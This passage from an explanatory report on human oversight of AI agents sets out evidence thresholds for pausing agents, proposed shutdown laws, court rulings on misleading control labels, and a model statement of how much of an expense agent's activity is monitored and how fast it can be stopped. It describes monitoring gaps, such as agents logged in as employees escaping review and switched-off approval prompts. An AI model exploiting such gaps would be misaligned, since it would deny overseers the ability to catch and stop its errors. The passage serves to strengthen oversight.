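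An evidence standard can be simple when stopping is cheap. Let p be the chance that the system is causing a harm that a stop would prevent, L the loss from that harm and C the cost of stopping. Stopping is worthwhile when

p > C / L

If pausing an expense agent costs $50 in delays and could prevent a $10,000 loss, pausing is worthwhile when the chance of that loss is above 0.5%, so an operator with a vague suspicion should pause it. Pausing an AI system that helps a hospital prioritise patients could itself cause serious harm, so the operator would need stronger evidence and a fallback. A company can work out such thresholds in advance, when nobody is under pressure.

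Legislators have proposed more detailed rules. California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to state in advance when they would carry out a full shutdown and to consider whether it would disrupt critical infrastructure. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after a defined incident and would require the company to preserve relevant records. Perez would add an interruption plan, agreed before deployment, that binds every firm needed to stop the system. Stop orders would include reasons and conditions for restarting, and would expire unless renewed.

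### Decided cases on misleading claims of control

Courts and agencies have sometimes treated an overstated control as deception without a special law on AI. In 2021 the Federal Court of Australia ruled that Google had misled some Android users about their location data. Setup screens led them to believe that only the "Location History" setting determined whether Google kept such data. Another setting, "Web & App Activity", also allowed Google to collect it and was on by default. The following year the court ordered Google to pay A$60 million.

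The "Location History" switch worked as designed, but users could reasonably think it covered more than it did, and the information that would have corrected them was on another screen. An agent's dashboard creates a similar risk if its "Pause" button pauses one action while others continue.

In December 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted an administrative judge's finding that Tesla's use of the name "Autopilot" was misleading. Tesla used the name for driver-assistance features that still needed a driver's constant attention, so it could lead buyers to supervise the car less than they needed to.

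Both cases concerned what companies told consumers. Deception could be harder to prove when a business buys an agent console, because the buyer may have a technical team and a contract that lists the limits. The decisions give companies a reason to label their controls accurately, but they came years after the conduct began, and an operator needs the correct label before relying on a control.

### A model coverage statement

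The statement below combines the rules and evidence on oversight, but no law or standard requires it in this form. It also draws on Gaube and colleagues' template for documenting oversight, which includes the signals that overseers receive, how often they check them, how the monitoring tools can fail and who has authority to halt the system. Gaube and colleagues applied the template to a hiring system and found that two official overseers might each leave a problem to the other.

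The example covers a company's expense agents in November, and the figures are invented.

| Item | Statement | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Monitored | 970 of the 1,000 claims that software accounts sent to the finance portal | None |
| Not monitored | The other 30 claims; agents logged in as employees (number unknown) | None |
| Safeguards switched off | Approval prompts for claims under $200 | Nuclear rule on bypassed systems |
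| Delay | Claims appear within 5 minutes; status changes to "unknown" if the portal doesn't respond for an hour | Grid rule on data quality; RTS 6 alerts |
| Reviewer | Software compares every monitored claim with its receipts; a person reads one in ten | Article 26; EDPS guidance |
| Measured detection | Software and reviewers together caught 62 of 100 planted errors before payment, including 9 of 20 wrong currencies | EDPS guidance |
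| Stop | The duty manager in finance may stop all agents; in 20 tests, the last claim arrived at most 9 seconds later; staff must withdraw submitted claims by hand | RTS 6; Article 14 |
| Last test | 12 November 2026, by internal audit | Annual review under Rule 15c3-5 |

Microsoft has also set a precedent for publishing the stop delay. According to Perez, its 2022 *Responsible AI Standard* has developers describe how they would roll back a system or turn off its features, including how long each takes to reach every endpoint.

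A manager can use the statement to estimate the overall catch rate. If errors are equally common in all 1,000 claims and nobody checks the other 30, the company catches about

0.97 × 0.62 ≈ 0.60

or 60% of errors. The true rate for the company's agents could be lower because nobody knows how many are logged in as employees. With 100 planted errors, the 62% is also uncertain, with a plausible range of about 52% to 71%. The result for wrong currencies is weaker evidence because it rests on only 20 cases, but it would still give the operator a good reason to open the Lisbon receipt.

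The full table is too long to keep in view, and a warning that nobody reads gives little protection. The dashboard could show one line, such as "970 of 1,000 known claims monitored; 62 of 100 planted errors caught", with the table one click away. The main screen should also show which safeguards are switched off, because this can change from one session to the next.

A company that publishes a catch rate has a reason to make the test easy, so someone outside the team that runs the agents should choose the planted errors, base them on real mistakes and report the results by type of error. After any change to the model, the tools or the way people review the work, the dashboard should show "not tested since the last change" instead of the old result until the company repeats the test.
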